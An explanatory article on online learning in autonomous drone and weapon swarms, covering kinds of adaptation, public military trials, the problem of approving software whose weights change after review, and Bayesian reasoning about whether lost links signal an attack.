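# Online learning in autonomous weapon swarms: adaptation after losses, and the problems of testing and oversight

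## What it means for a weapon swarm to learn after deployment

Online learning in autonomous weapon swarms is the continued training, after deployment, of the software that steers groups of armed or scouting drones. Learned drone controllers usually stop learning before deployment. Some militaries and companies want swarms to keep learning because jamming, losses and new enemy tactics can soon make a model out of date. *Synthetic and federated training* (Thomas, 2026) reported that militaries increasingly consider real-time battlefield learning for drones. Such learning complicates the approval of weapons before use, because the software may change after reviewers have examined it.

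### Basic terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The definition covers weapons with fixed software as well as weapons that learn. A swarm is a group of uncrewed units that coordinate with one another, so that each unit doesn't need an operator to steer it. Neither term implies the other, since a swarm of scouting drones may carry no weapon and a single munition can be an autonomous weapon system.

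In a classic swarm, each unit applies simple rules to what it can sense nearby, and no unit holds a plan for the whole group. Hepworth, Yaxley and colleagues (2022) write in *Report on Applied Research Directions and Future Opportunities for Swarm Systems*, a survey published by the Australian Army, that some modern swarms keep elements of central coordination. The group's behaviour is called emergent when it arises from interaction between units and nobody can work it out from one unit's rules alone.

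Each unit has a policy, the rule that turns what it senses and remembers into an action. The policy can be written as *a* = π(*o*, *h*; *w*), where *a* is the action, *o* the current sensor reading, *h* the memory of earlier readings, and *w* the weights. The weights are the numbers in a neural network that determine its behavior, and learning changes them. A typical training step computes the direction in which a small change to the weights would most improve the policy's score, then moves them slightly in that direction.

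For example, a toy policy with a single weight might multiply a radio-interference reading by that weight and turn the drone back whenever the product exceeds 0.40. With a weight of 0.40 and a reading of 0.8, the product is 0.32 and the drone flies on. If training raises the weight to 0.55, the same reading gives 0.44 and the drone turns back.

Offline learning ends before deployment, so the weights stay fixed in use. Online learning continues after deployment and changes the weights or other stored parameters. Legal writers also call it *in situ* learning.

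### Why units fall silent

A unit has a lost link when it can no longer, for any reason, exchange messages with its operator or with other units. An enemy transmitter can jam the signal, and *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes drone operators in an intense cat-and-mouse game over frequency jamming. Hills and buildings can also block radio waves, a radio or battery can fail, or the enemy can shoot the unit down.

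Units can lose contact when they move out of range, and the swarm's own task can make this more likely. Spreading out lets a swarm search more ground, but Hepworth and colleagues note that communication range generally limits how far the units can spread. They also call effective communication essential to every swarming behaviour, and describe direct communication as sensitive to interference in contested areas. This heavy dependence on communication gives an opponent strong reason to attack the links between units.

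To the rest of the swarm, all of these causes look alike at first. The messages stop.

### One silence and four kinds of adaptation

Suppose eight drones are searching a valley, each reporting its position once a second, and one stops reporting in the tenth minute. People call at least four quite different responses to this "adaptive."

The simplest response to a lost link is a fixed rule that engineers write and approve before the flight. Andreas Hellander heads Scaleout, a Swedish company that sells software for training models on scattered military data. In the TechRadar interview *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, he said that a drone without a link falls back on behaviour approved in advance. Depending on the mission, it flies home, lands, waits in place or carries on with a limited task. If one drone in a swarm of eight loses contact,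 the other seven could have a matching rule, such as dividing its search area among its neighbours after 30 seconds. The swarm's behaviour changes, but it hasn't learned anything, because it will respond to the hundredth lost link in the same way as the first. A reviewer can read that response in the written rule.

A trained policy can respond more flexibly without changing its weights if memory is one of its inputs. Civil research on flight control has demonstrated this. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 policies in simulation, each for a different simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), and then trained one small network to imitate them all. The network has only 2,084 parameters and a loop that carries information from one moment to the next. In tests on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, it adjusted to unfamiliar machines within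 milliseconds and without retraining. *MAVEN* (2026) reports a similar result for a quadrotor that flew the same course three times, with experimenters attaching magnetic weights between flights. Its policy inferred the changed mass from recent flight experience.

In the valley, such a policy would retain some record of the silence and of any interference before it. For the rest of the flight, it might route the other drones around that spot. Once a technician clears the memory, the policy again behaves as it did at take-off. Researchers often call this online adaptation or in-context learning, which is one source of the confusion. Under the definitions above, it is offline learning because the weights never change. The practical difference from online learning is smaller if a unit keeps its memory between missions.

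Retraining at a ground node changes the model's weights between missions. The surviving drones bring their recordings back to the node, a computer at a base or in a vehicle. In the process Hellander described to TechRadar, software selects the images most likely to improve the model, a person labels them, and the node fine-tunes the model and tests it against a benchmark. The new model can then run alongside the current one in "shadow mode" before an operator approves it. Drones on the next day's mission carry the new weights.

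Several sites can pool what they learn through federated learning, in which each node trains on its own data and shares only model updates for others to combine. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026), a sales brochure, claims the company has tested this process in live exercises with real drone feeds. Ukraine trains models centrally on combat data. According to LB.ua's *Міністр оборони* (2026), defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the country had millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Networks trained on these frames already detect ground and air targets in DELTA, a Ukrainian military system, and the government was opening the training platform to foreign partners.

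The remaining possibility is that the drones' weights change on board during the mission. The surviving drones would treat the apparent loss as a bad outcome and compute an update in flight that makes the actions preceding the loss less likely in future. Clearing the memory would then no longer restore the original behaviour.

Hardware that can make small updates of this sort exists in civil research. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, Altawaitan and Atanasov (2026) let a real quadrotor update its internal model of its own motion while carrying a payload equal to 35% of its weight. Their method freezes the original network and adjusts only a small correction to each layer. The correction starts at zero, so resetting it recovers the original model. An earlier project, *Training on the Fly* (2024), fine-tuned a network aboard a nano-drone in 510 milliseconds,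 using 19 milliwatts and one megabyte of memory. Neither experiment involved a weapon or a swarm. Hellander told TechRadar that onboard learning exists in research, that small platforms typically run their models in flight without retraining them, and that uncontrolled retraining during a mission "creates serious assurance problems".

For oversight, a pause in which a person can test and approve each new version matters more than where the learning computer is located. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the learning for a real quadrotor on a workstation on the ground. Each round of learning took about nine seconds, and the workstation began using the new weights while the drone was still flying. Over roughly 100 seconds of flight, the drone's top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second. The equipment resembles a ground node, but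 the learning loop left no pause for a person to test and approve each version.

### The case for learning in the field

The argument for adaptation starts from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Snow changes how terrain looks, a replacement camera produces different images, and an enemy who has lost vehicles to drones will try new camouflage or jamming. Scaleout argues in a post about its own research project that models trained on older data quickly lose their value in conflict zones. The company sells the remedy, so its claim about the size of the problem deserves some caution, but Ren and colleagues, who have no weapon to sell, make the same point about flight control. They observe that worn hardware, draining batteries and complex airflow create differences between training and reality that a fixed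 policy cannot correct. Designers then have to compensate with wide safety margins, which reduce performance.

The benefit of changing a network's weights after deployment depends on how unfamiliar the conditions are. *Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compared a policy that retrains within seconds with DATT, a learned controller whose network stays fixed in flight. With no disturbance, DATT hovered slightly better. Under small disturbances the two were almost equal, with average errors of 0.008 and 0.009 metres. Under large disturbances the errors were 0.105 metres for the retraining policy and 0.231 for DATT. These experiments measured how well a quadrotor stayed in place and did not directly test target recognition, but they suggest that retraining adds little to a good fixed policy until conditions move well outside its training.

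Central retraining is difficult because combat footage is often too sensitive to move, too large for a weak connection and too slow to label by hand, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*, which draws on a company statement. Few public figures exist for the resulting delay. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* claims that the company cut a months-long update of the Aegis combat system to days or even hours. Aegis is a naval system rather than a drone swarm, but the claim suggests how slow conventional software approval can be.

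The value of adapting faster depends on how often the enemy changes. Suppose an opponent alters its jamming every 28 days and retraining takes 14. The swarm then flies with an outdated model half the time. If a node near the front cuts retraining to one day, the model is outdated for only one day in 28, or about 4% of the time. In this example, most of the benefit comes from faster retraining on the ground, and a person still approves each version. Changing weights in flight helps mainly when conditions shift within a single mission.

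Cybenko and Hallman (2021), in *Attritable multi-agent learning*, argue that militaries should expect such shifts. They assume an adversary as capable and agile as one's own side, and conclude that a swarm must improve even within one engagement while tolerating attrition, the loss of units during a mission. In their proposal, which they support with simulations, they accept that some units will perform below their best, and may be lost, so that the group can find out what works. If they are right about the pace of combat, retraining overnight comes too late. Their premise does not establish whether real engagements last long enough, and give clear enough feedback, for a swarm to learn anything reliable.

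### Approval of one version, action by another

Onboard adaptation is attractive when a drone loses its link to the ground, because the drone can no longer receive a better model. But its operator also cannot see what it is doing, correct it or call it back. In the architecture that Hellander described to TechRadar, a disconnected node keeps running its last approved model and stores its detections until a link returns. A drone that learned while disconnected could reconnect with weights that no person had examined, and eight drones cut off at different moments could reconnect with eight different sets.

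Hellander also separated operating without a connection from operating without human authority, and called the latter a policy, legal and ethical decision. Online learning makes that separation harder to maintain. A commander who authorises a mission at take-off relies on what testers know about the swarm's control policy at that point, but an hour later the policy may have changed while the authorisation is still in force.

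The central question is therefore how far approval of the first version applies to the version that later acts. A fixed lost-link rule poses little difficulty, because the two versions are identical and the rule is short enough to check. A fixed policy with memory also keeps its approved weights, but its response depends on everything it has observed during the flight. Even a single link that is either up or down at 20 successive moments has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible histories. When the policy is retrained at a ground node, the old approval hardly applies to the new weights, but testers have an opportunity to examine them and issue a new approval.

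Weight changes during a mission remove that opportunity. The original approval can then cover the later version only if something connects the two, such as a limit on what the learning may alter, or a run-time monitor, a separate and simpler mechanism that can block an action or impose a safe fallback. Legal review needs the same kind of connection. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to assess new or modified weapons, and lawyers distinguish between optimising a behaviour and modifying it. The size of the weight change alone cannot show which has happened, because in the toy policy above, a shift of 0.15 in one number was enough to reverse the drone's action.

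## What has been shown in trials

In most public trials, drones have run fixed models, and people have retrained those models on the ground. The drones perform what engineers call inference at the edge, which means running a finished model on a computer close to the sensor without changing its weights. Training at the edge means changing the weights on such a computer. *AI development, training at the tactical edge inches towards reality*, an undated Janes article by Munoz, draws on an interview with Justin Neroda, a vice president at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. Munoz reported that AI tools then entering US service could run models at the edge, but that training there was "relatively non-existent". Neroda expected it to become more common.

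The trials that come closest to showing something more are two military exercises in England, a series of tests by the Swedish company Scaleout, and an American flight test.

### Retraining "in flight" at Upavon

The boldest official claim is about a trial that delegations from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States watched on 28 April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in southwest England. The three countries work together on AI and other technologies under Pillar II of AUKUS, their security partnership. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) described the trial as an intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance mission. It said the trial's world firsts included "live retraining at the edge of models in flight" and the exchange of models between the three nations' drones.

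Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory led the trial, which involved more than 70 military and civilian staff and contractors, according to Breaking Defense's *The AI side of AUKUS*. British Ghost drones and Australian CT220s took part, along with tanks, other armoured vehicles, a hired self-propelled gun and an infantry fighting vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc. The British defence ministry did not make clear which vehicles carried AI and which served as targets, though the self-propelled gun and the Eastern Bloc vehicle were probably targets.

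The machines worked together as a swarm, but the only learning reported was in what they could recognise. The ministry said the teams quickly updated the models to include new targets, shared them among the partners and retrained them for different missions. It did not claim that the swarm had learned a new way to coordinate.

Adding a new type of target to a recognition model usually requires a person to label examples. Suppose a network has learned to recognise tanks and trucks. For each object in an image, it produces one score per type, perhaps 0.7 for tank and 0.2 for truck, and reports the type with the higher score. It can only classify a self-propelled gun as a tank or a truck, or miss it. To add the gun, engineers give the network a third output and train it on pictures labelled as self-propelled guns. The network can't match the new type to its name without these labels, so somebody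 at Upavon probably supplied them or prepared them in advance, although the official accounts don't describe this step.

The phrase "in flight" does not specify where the training happened. A computer on the drone may have changed the weights during the mission, which would be onboard learning in the full sense. A ground computer may instead have retrained the model and sent the new weights by radio to a drone still in the air, much as Ren and colleagues did with their civil quadrotor. The phrase may also mean only that the teams retrained models while the exercise was under way. Savage, in *UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI trial*, kept the words in quotation marks when she reported that the teams had modified the models to take in new targets and adapt to changing missions.

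If the official wording is literally true, the Upavon trial is a public military example of a model's weights changing while a drone was flying. The governments did not disclose how many images the retraining used, how long it took or whether recognition improved. They also did not say whether anyone tested and approved a new version before a drone used it, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was ordinary ground retraining with a fast radio link or the kind of change without human supervision that worries reviewers. None of the published accounts mentions a weapon on the drones.

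### More drones and slower learning on Salisbury Plain

The three countries tested drone swarms again in the Army Warfighting Experiment 2026, a three-week exercise on Salisbury Plain. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* reports that operators received an area and a mission profile, then launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. The swarm software divided the area among the drones, which scanned their parts and sent images to an operator's device. Lance Corporal Kai Smith, one of the operators, called it "pretty simple AI software".

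The department reported that repeated cycles of identification and confirmation refined the models as the missions went on, making them better at spotting targets in difficult woodland. Hing-Wah Kwok, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, praised the ability to "retrain new models in the field" and exchange them quickly with partners through common standards.

This probably means that the software proposed targets, people accepted or rejected them, and their answers became training data. If soldiers reviewed 200 detections and rejected 60 as tree trunks and shadows, the next version of the model could learn from those 60 mistakes. This would be retraining between missions, but the department did not say where the computer was or whether any drone received a new model while flying.

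Nothing in the department's account suggests that the rule for dividing the search area changed with experience. A six-drone swarm whose recognition model improves each evening still coordinates the same way on the last day as on the first, so the approval of its coordination software remains as valid as it was.

The exercise tested the models in nearly continuous rain and ended with a series of assessed missions, but the department published no scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It is also hard to tell how much of it came from the model and how much from operators who, after three weeks, had become better at using the equipment. The experiment gives a clearer account than Upavon of people and drones working together, but it did not produce another claim of retraining in flight.

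### A disconnected node and the meaning of active learning

Scaleout's test with the Swedish Air Force used two ground nodes, neither of which was a drone, and a control system in the cloud. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* summarises the account that the company published on 30 June 2026. ALPHA stood at an air base and had a stable connection. BRAVO was in a laboratory in Uppsala, where the connection got worse and then disappeared.

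While offline, BRAVO kept running its recognition model and "active learning" at the full rate at which images arrived, and it stored its detections locally. When the connection returned, the node first sent a heartbeat, a short signal that it was working. It then sent, in order, critical alerts, measurements of drift (how far new data had moved from the data the model had learned from), model updates and routine telemetry.

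The term "active learning" often refers only to choosing useful examples for later training. For example, a node might receive 1,000 images, and its model might give each one a probability of containing a vehicle. If that probability is above 0.95 or below 0.05 for 970 of them, the software sets aside the other 30, where the predictions are less certain, because training on correct labels for those would improve the model most. The model's weights change only after someone has labelled the 30 images and a computer has trained the model on them.

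Hellander used the term this way when he described Scaleout's retraining process to TechRadar. Ultralytics (2026), whose recognition models Scaleout uses, described the same process and explained that retraining happens on the ground because it takes far more computing power than running a finished model, which a drone's small computer can do.

BRAVO's "active learning" therefore most likely meant selecting images while offline. The speed that Tom's Hardware reported supports this interpretation, because a frame rate makes sense for software that judges each image as it arrives, but not for training, which makes repeated passes over a labelled collection. The "model updates" in the queue leave some doubt. BRAVO may have fine-tuned its model during the disconnection, or the queue may have had a place for updates from any source. Even if BRAVO did fine-tune the model, this would have happened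 on a laboratory computer, where staff could inspect the result before any aircraft used it.

News reports have blurred the distinction. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news outlet, reported that the June test had proved that field nodes could continue training AI after losing contact with a central laboratory. Tom's Hardware reported that the laboratory node lost contact while the node at the air base stayed connected. Defence Blog used the headline "Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat" for an article about a partnership between Scaleout and AI Verse, a French maker of artificial training images. The article describes the companies' goals and reports no combat trial of their combined system.

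Oracle supplied computers for FEDAIR, Scaleout's project in NATO's DIANA accelerator for new defence technology, and has made a stronger claim about disconnected learning. It said that the project had demonstrated continuous learning among drones and ground units, with local command centres combining model updates even when cut off from central command. This is still retraining on the ground, but a headquarters that normally approves each shared model cannot do so while the link is down, so approval falls to the local commander or to nobody. Oracle's account needs independent confirmation because the company has an interest in presenting its hardware as ready for the field.

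Scaleout wants to shorten the learning cycle further. According to TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*, Hellander hopes to release several new versions within a single day or operation, using computers at platoon or company command posts. Ultralytics claimed that a process that once took weeks or months already takes days or hours. That pace leaves little time for human approval. If a node produced a new version every three hours, and testing and approving it took one hour, the check would take up a third of each cycle, and a commander under pressure would have a strong reason to shorten the check.

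### A drone that selected its own target

Early in 2026 Scaleout also took part in strike demonstrations with BAE Systems Bofors, a Swedish arms manufacturer. They were part of ALMA, a project for a cheap loitering munition, a weapon that searches an area before it strikes. At the manufacturer's Winter Demo in January, a drone detected and located several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware reported that the search lasted about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. A person pressed a button to start the system, and a pilot stood by to take over.

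In the demonstration the drone therefore acted as an autonomous weapon system, although people had decided a great deal beforehand, including the limits of the mission. Amir (2026) emphasised in the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human.

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), Scaleout's technical account of a demonstration at Karlskoga in Sweden, describes how the drone responded to what it detected without learning, though much of its behaviour could look like learning to an observer. The drone kept a list of detected objects and ranked them with a scoring formula. If a more important target came into view, the ranking changed and the drone could turn towards it. When a target disappeared behind cover, the drone saved its last known position and went there to look again. The list and the saved position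 changed throughout the flight, but Scaleout described no onboard change to the scoring formula or to the weights of the recognition model. Of the four kinds of adaptation, this is closest to a fixed rule, with a temporary record of what the drone has seen as one of its inputs.

On its home page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, Scaleout wrote that it had enabled drones "to learn and operate" in the Arctic at the Winter Demo, and that models on its platform train on the device itself. The technical account instead places the training at ground stations, which share model updates with one another. Where the two conflict, the technical account deserves more trust because it explains each component, while the home page offers a slogan.

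Scaleout wrote in the technical account that its platform can send updated models to single drones or whole swarms "without manual intervention", while Hellander told TechRadar that an operator approves a candidate model first. These statements can both be true if a person approves the model once and software then distributes it. In that case, the operator's approval is a setting or procedure that the military customer has to keep in place. Nothing in the technical account suggests that the platform would block distribution of an unapproved model.

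Basic facts about the demonstrations are also unclear. Tom's Hardware treated the Winter Demo and the Karlskoga flight as separate events. But Hellander said that the public demonstration with BAE took place at −18°C, the temperature Scaleout gave for Karlskoga, so the two may have been the same event. Scaleout emphasised that the drone worked without a network connection, yet a standby pilot needs some radio link to take control. Scaleout's statement probably means that the drone did not depend on a link, not that it had none.

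Scaleout tested the system at Karlskoga on a single aircraft and called coordination among several drones "the logical next step". ALMA is not in service. Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale up* calls it a concept that Bofors presented in January, and Tom's Hardware noted that the demonstrations came before any official NATO procurement order or use in combat.

### New routes around unknown transmitters

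The American test involved several aircraft and a faster response to an electronic threat. It grew out of a February 2026 simulation in which drones identified safe areas and manoeuvred by themselves, according to the US defence company L3Harris (2026). On 16 July the company announced a real flight that combined its Green Wolf drone and DiSCO, a system that gathers and shares information about electromagnetic signals, with Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomous flight software (L3Harris, 2026). A drone detected and characterised unknown threats on a live test range, DiSCO shared the data, and Hivemind sent the aircraft behind it through a safer zone without intervention by a human operator.

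The later aircraft benefited from something an earlier one had encountered, which people hope a learning swarm would achieve, but ordinary route planning can produce the same result. Suppose a planner gives the northern route a score of 10 and the southern route a score of 12, and always picks the lower score. It sends the first drone north. The drone detects a transmitter, and the planner adds 5 to the northern route's score on its map. The next drone goes south, because 12 is less than 15. The planner is still using the same rule to choose a route, so if someone deletes the added 5 from the map, it sends the next drone north again.

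Calling a transmitter "unknown" doesn't establish that the system learned online either. A transmitter may be unknown because nobody knew its position, or because its signal matched nothing in the system's records. Software can often describe such a signal by its frequency and strength without any training. L3Harris did not claim that the system permanently stored the new description and used it to classify signals on later missions. That would have been closer to online learning, which includes changes to stored parameters other than weights.

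The announcement does not give the number of aircraft and transmitters, the number of attempts or the rate of success. Both companies sell the products involved, and the praise in the announcement comes from their own executives. The test supports only the conclusion that drones on a test range could share a warning and change course without an operator. L3Harris did not report losing an aircraft, so the test provides no evidence about how a swarm responds to a loss.

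### Evidence from combat

Drones in the war in Ukraine face constant jamming, but their best-documented adaptations happen between missions rather than through online learning in flight. According to Fortune (2025), many American drones could not cope with Russian jamming, but Shield AI's V-BAT, a surveillance drone, passed demanding Ukrainian jamming tests after eight months of development work in 2024. The company said that in 2025 the drones flew more than 35 missions and identified more than 200 Russian targets. Ukraine also trains recognition models centrally, away from the aircraft.

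Some Ukrainian attack drones carry AI on board. *Ukranian Drones*, a repost of a press article and therefore a weak source, reports that designers had used AI to automate several consecutive steps of a mission, but that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step. One Ukrainian company had trained software to hunt for and identify a stationary target. Drones under full human control remained far more common and caused most battlefield wounds. None of this indicates that a trained model's weights change in flight.

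None of the trials or combat reports described here involved an armed swarm that changed its targeting weights during a battle. Separate tests have demonstrated parts of this capability. The AUKUS teams retrained models for groups of surveillance drones, and the Swedish drone struck a target with a fixed model. Combining retraining with strikes would require more than adding a weapon to a drone, because the swarm would also need feedback on whether its past decisions were correct.

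Civil experiments with learning in flight avoid that difficulty. A quadrotor that is set to hover at 2.0 metres and measures its height as 1.8 can immediately use the 0.2-metre error to adjust its weights. A drone that attacks a vehicle gets no comparable measurement. An explosion shows that it hit something, but not whether the object was a tank, a decoy or a civilian tractor. Somebody has to examine the images and identify the object, which is why recognition models usually learn on the ground.

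This makes onboard learning of targets difficult, but it does not prove that nobody has tried it. Armed forces keep their most advanced methods secret, and they and their suppliers choose what to make public. Companies, by contrast, have a commercial incentive to announce a weapon that learns, and some already describe ordinary retraining in those terms.

Combat footage would not show how a drone had adapted. If a drone ignores a decoy that a similar drone attacked the day before, it may have received new weights from a ground node, changed its weights on board or stored the decoy's position. Investigators could tell these explanations apart only with a reliable record of the model and data on the drone at the time.

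## How a swarm infers an attack from lost communication

None of the trials described so far shows how a swarm interprets the loss of a unit. Published work on this consists mainly of theory, simulations and laboratory tests. Much of it treats silence as evidence that makes each possible explanation more or less likely, depending on how often that explanation would produce silence.

A swarm can infer an attack from silence only if its designer has listed attack as a possible explanation. In *Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations* (2026), robots explore without communicating and predict where their teammates should be. If a robot does not see a teammate where it expected to, it treats this as evidence that the teammate has found a task. A military designer would add jamming and enemy fire to the list, but the list should still include harmless explanations.

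### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 5% chance is the same as odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. For a silent drone, the rule is:

odds of attack after the silence = odds before it × *P*(silence | attack) / *P*(silence | no attack)

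Here *P*(silence | attack) means the probability of silence if there is an attack. Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio.

In an invented example, the chance of an attack on the eight drones searching a valley is 5% before the flight. A drone falls silent with probability 0.6 if there is an attack and 0.1 if there isn't. When one drone stops reporting, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, so the odds of an attack rise from 1:19 to 6:19, a probability of 6 / 25, or 24%. An attack is now almost five times as likely as before, but a harmless cause is still about three times as likely as an attack.

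Drones that keep reporting are evidence too. A drone stays in contact with probability 0.4 under attack and 0.9 otherwise, so each one still reporting multiplies the odds of attack by about 0.44. If one drone falls silent while another keeps reporting, and the two links fail independently, the chance of attack is about 12%. Software that counts only the silent drones will overestimate the chance of attack.

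The answer also depends heavily on how often drones fail without being attacked. In *Behaviorally Adaptive Multi-Robot Hazard Localization in Failure-Prone, Communication-Denied Environments*, Srivastava, Suresh and Nieto-Granda (2025) simulated robots that map hazards such as fire, gas and radiation. Two of them work at the US Army Research Laboratory. They considered probabilities from 0.70 to 0.99 that a hazard destroys a robot, and from 0.01 to 0.30 that a robot breaks down in a safe place. The likelihood ratio for one lost robot, which is the first probability divided by the second, therefore ranges from 2.3 to 99. If the initial chance of a hazard is 5%, one loss would raise it to 11% at the lowest ratio and 84% at the highest.

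### Several silences with one cause

Suppose three drones in the valley fall silent. If the software treats the silences as independent, it multiplies the odds of an attack by 6 three times. The odds rise to 216 to 19, or a 92% chance.

That calculation is wrong if the drones share a cause of failure. Suppose all three are flying behind the same hill and lose contact together or not at all. Without an attack, the chance that all three fall silent is then 0.1, not 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. Under attack, the chance is 0.6, the same as for one drone. The likelihood ratio is still 6 and the estimate stays at 24%, because the second and third silences add no information. If the software also has a map showing that the hill blocks the signal, silence is likely with or without an attack, and the estimate should fall back towards 5%.

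Real links usually lie between these extremes. For instance, one harmless silence might raise the chance of the next from 0.1 to 0.5, while under attack each drone still falls silent with probability 0.6. After three silences, the chance of attack would then be about 31%.

In *Correlated Link Shadow Fading in Multi-hop Wireless Networks*, Agrawal and Patwari (2008) measured this kind of dependence. They placed 16 small radios on a classroom floor, scattered ten cardboard boxes wrapped in aluminium foil among them, and rearranged the boxes 15 times. Links that ran close together tended to weaken together, with correlations of up to 0.33. They then calculated how often a message would fail on every route. For three radios with reliable links, failure was 120% more likely than if the links had weakened independently, and for four radios it was 200% more likely.

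These radios stood still in a small room, so the figures do not transfer to drones above a valley, but the direction of the error probably does. A model that assumes losses are independent underestimates how often harmless group losses happen, so when one occurs, the model overestimates the probability of an attack.

Shared hardware has a similar effect. In *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms*, a review of research on mixed swarms, Joshi, Chu and colleagues (2026) note that a failure affecting one unit is likely to affect all others of the same design. One software fault could silence eight identical drones within a minute, and a model that assumes drones fail independently would treat this as overwhelming evidence of an attack.

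### When to act on a suspicion

A probability of attack does not determine what the swarm should do. The designer also has to compare the cost of a false alarm, *F*, with the cost of a miss, *M*. If the chance of attack is *p*, responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Responding is cheaper once *p* rises above this threshold:

threshold = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

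If the designer rates a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / 5, or 20%. A single silent drone, which indicates a 24% chance of attack, is enough to trigger the response. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 9 / 10, or 90%. The swarm should then ignore one silent drone, and also three silent drones behind one hill. But software that wrongly treats those three silences as independent will calculate a 92% chance of attack and respond despite the high threshold.

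The appropriate costs depend on the response. Climbing to regain a signal uses some battery, while abandoning a search may waste the whole mission.

Ba, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Stealthy Jamming Attacks in UAV Networks*, simulated one of the milder responses, in which a drone notices that a link within the swarm has weakened and decides whether to ask the sender to transmit with more power. The interference may come from a jammer or from a harmless drone using the same frequencies. They set the loss from a false alarm at 1.20 and the loss from a miss at 6.00. Those values alone would put the threshold for responding at about a 17% probability of jamming, but their formula also includes a penalty for the extra power and the gain in data rate.

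A jammer in this model can choose its power so that the link looks the same as it would beside a harmless drone. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability of jamming stays at the assumed starting value of 35%. Because this is above the 17% threshold, the starting assumption and the two loss ratings would be enough to justify more power, even though the drone has learned nothing from the signal. That may be acceptable when the only result is a stronger transmission, but the same calculation could trigger a far more harmful response.

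In the simulations, the defending drone did better with this method than by always boosting power, never boosting it or using a fixed signal threshold. But the model is simpler than a real radio link, because each type of interferer produces one exact signal quality at each power level. An observation therefore either identifies the jammer with certainty or adds no information. Ba and colleagues measured the benefit to the defender but did not report how often the method would raise false alarms or miss jammers on real radios.

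### How well detectors tell the causes apart

Jamming is easier to recognise while some of the signal still arrives. A receiver can estimate what share of messages should get through and flag possible jamming if the actual share is much lower. In a laboratory experiment with three software-defined radios, this approach kept both false alarms and misses below 5% on links that normally delivered more than half their messages. It is less useful once a drone stops transmitting, because the channel is empty whether the drone's battery died or the enemy shot it down.

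Attacks are harder to detect in field conditions. The survey *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) explains that microwave signals and overlapping Wi-Fi channels can cause more false jamming alarms, while jamming that adapts to resemble normal traffic can be missed more often. An attacker may also use a captured or hostile drone to delay messages without stopping them. *DATAMUt* (2025), which proposes algorithms to detect such delays, says that the drones' movement and unreliable links make short malicious delays hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. The available defences are also hard to compare, because small drones have no standard benchmark for resistance to jamming, as *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) points out.

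Robot swarms can also check their own members for faults. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023) lists several methods, including signals inspired by fireflies and comparing a robot's behaviour with a simulation or with its neighbours' behaviour. Such checks can raise many false alarms. *Bugs with Features* (2025) describes robots about five centimetres long that use vision to judge whether their neighbours are working normally. In repeated runs with 40 fault-free robots, each robot wrongly classified about one to two neighbours as faulty on average, or roughly 40 to 80 false judgements across the swarm in every cycle of checks.

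Undetected faults can also become more frequent even when the detection rate is good. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) calculates the rate of undetected faults as the fault rate multiplied by one minus the detection accuracy. In its simulation of 200 robots, the fault rate rose from 0.10 to 0.35 during a 20-second burst. If accuracy had improved from 80% to 90% at the same time, the rate of undetected faults would still have risen from 0.020 to 0.035. Accuracy did improve in the simulation as faults became more common, but the swarm had lost around half its robots by the end of the burst. An attack could produce the same pattern, with most misses occurring when the swarm is losing units quickly.

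A swarm can also make the opposite mistake and count a lost unit as active. In *Autonomous Situational Awareness for Robotic Swarms in High-Risk Environments*, Hill, Thomas and Larson (2021) simulated a central command system that tracks a swarm with sensors and infers a loss when a unit stops producing measurements. Stray readings near a disabled unit sometimes made the tracker register it as still moving. The false track lasted one time step, and the system could correct any resulting change of plan within five seconds. A lasting error would matter more. In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that a planning model greatly overestimates the strength of a defence if it lets destroyed defenders keep repelling attackers.

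### Losses that nobody can label

A swarm that learns online might try to improve its estimates of how often attacks and harmless causes produce silence (0.6 and 0.1 in the valley example). To do so, it needs past silences with correct labels, such as "shot down", "battery failed" or "behind a hill". The most important events often leave no label, because a destroyed drone cannot report what happened to it and its recordings are usually lost with it.

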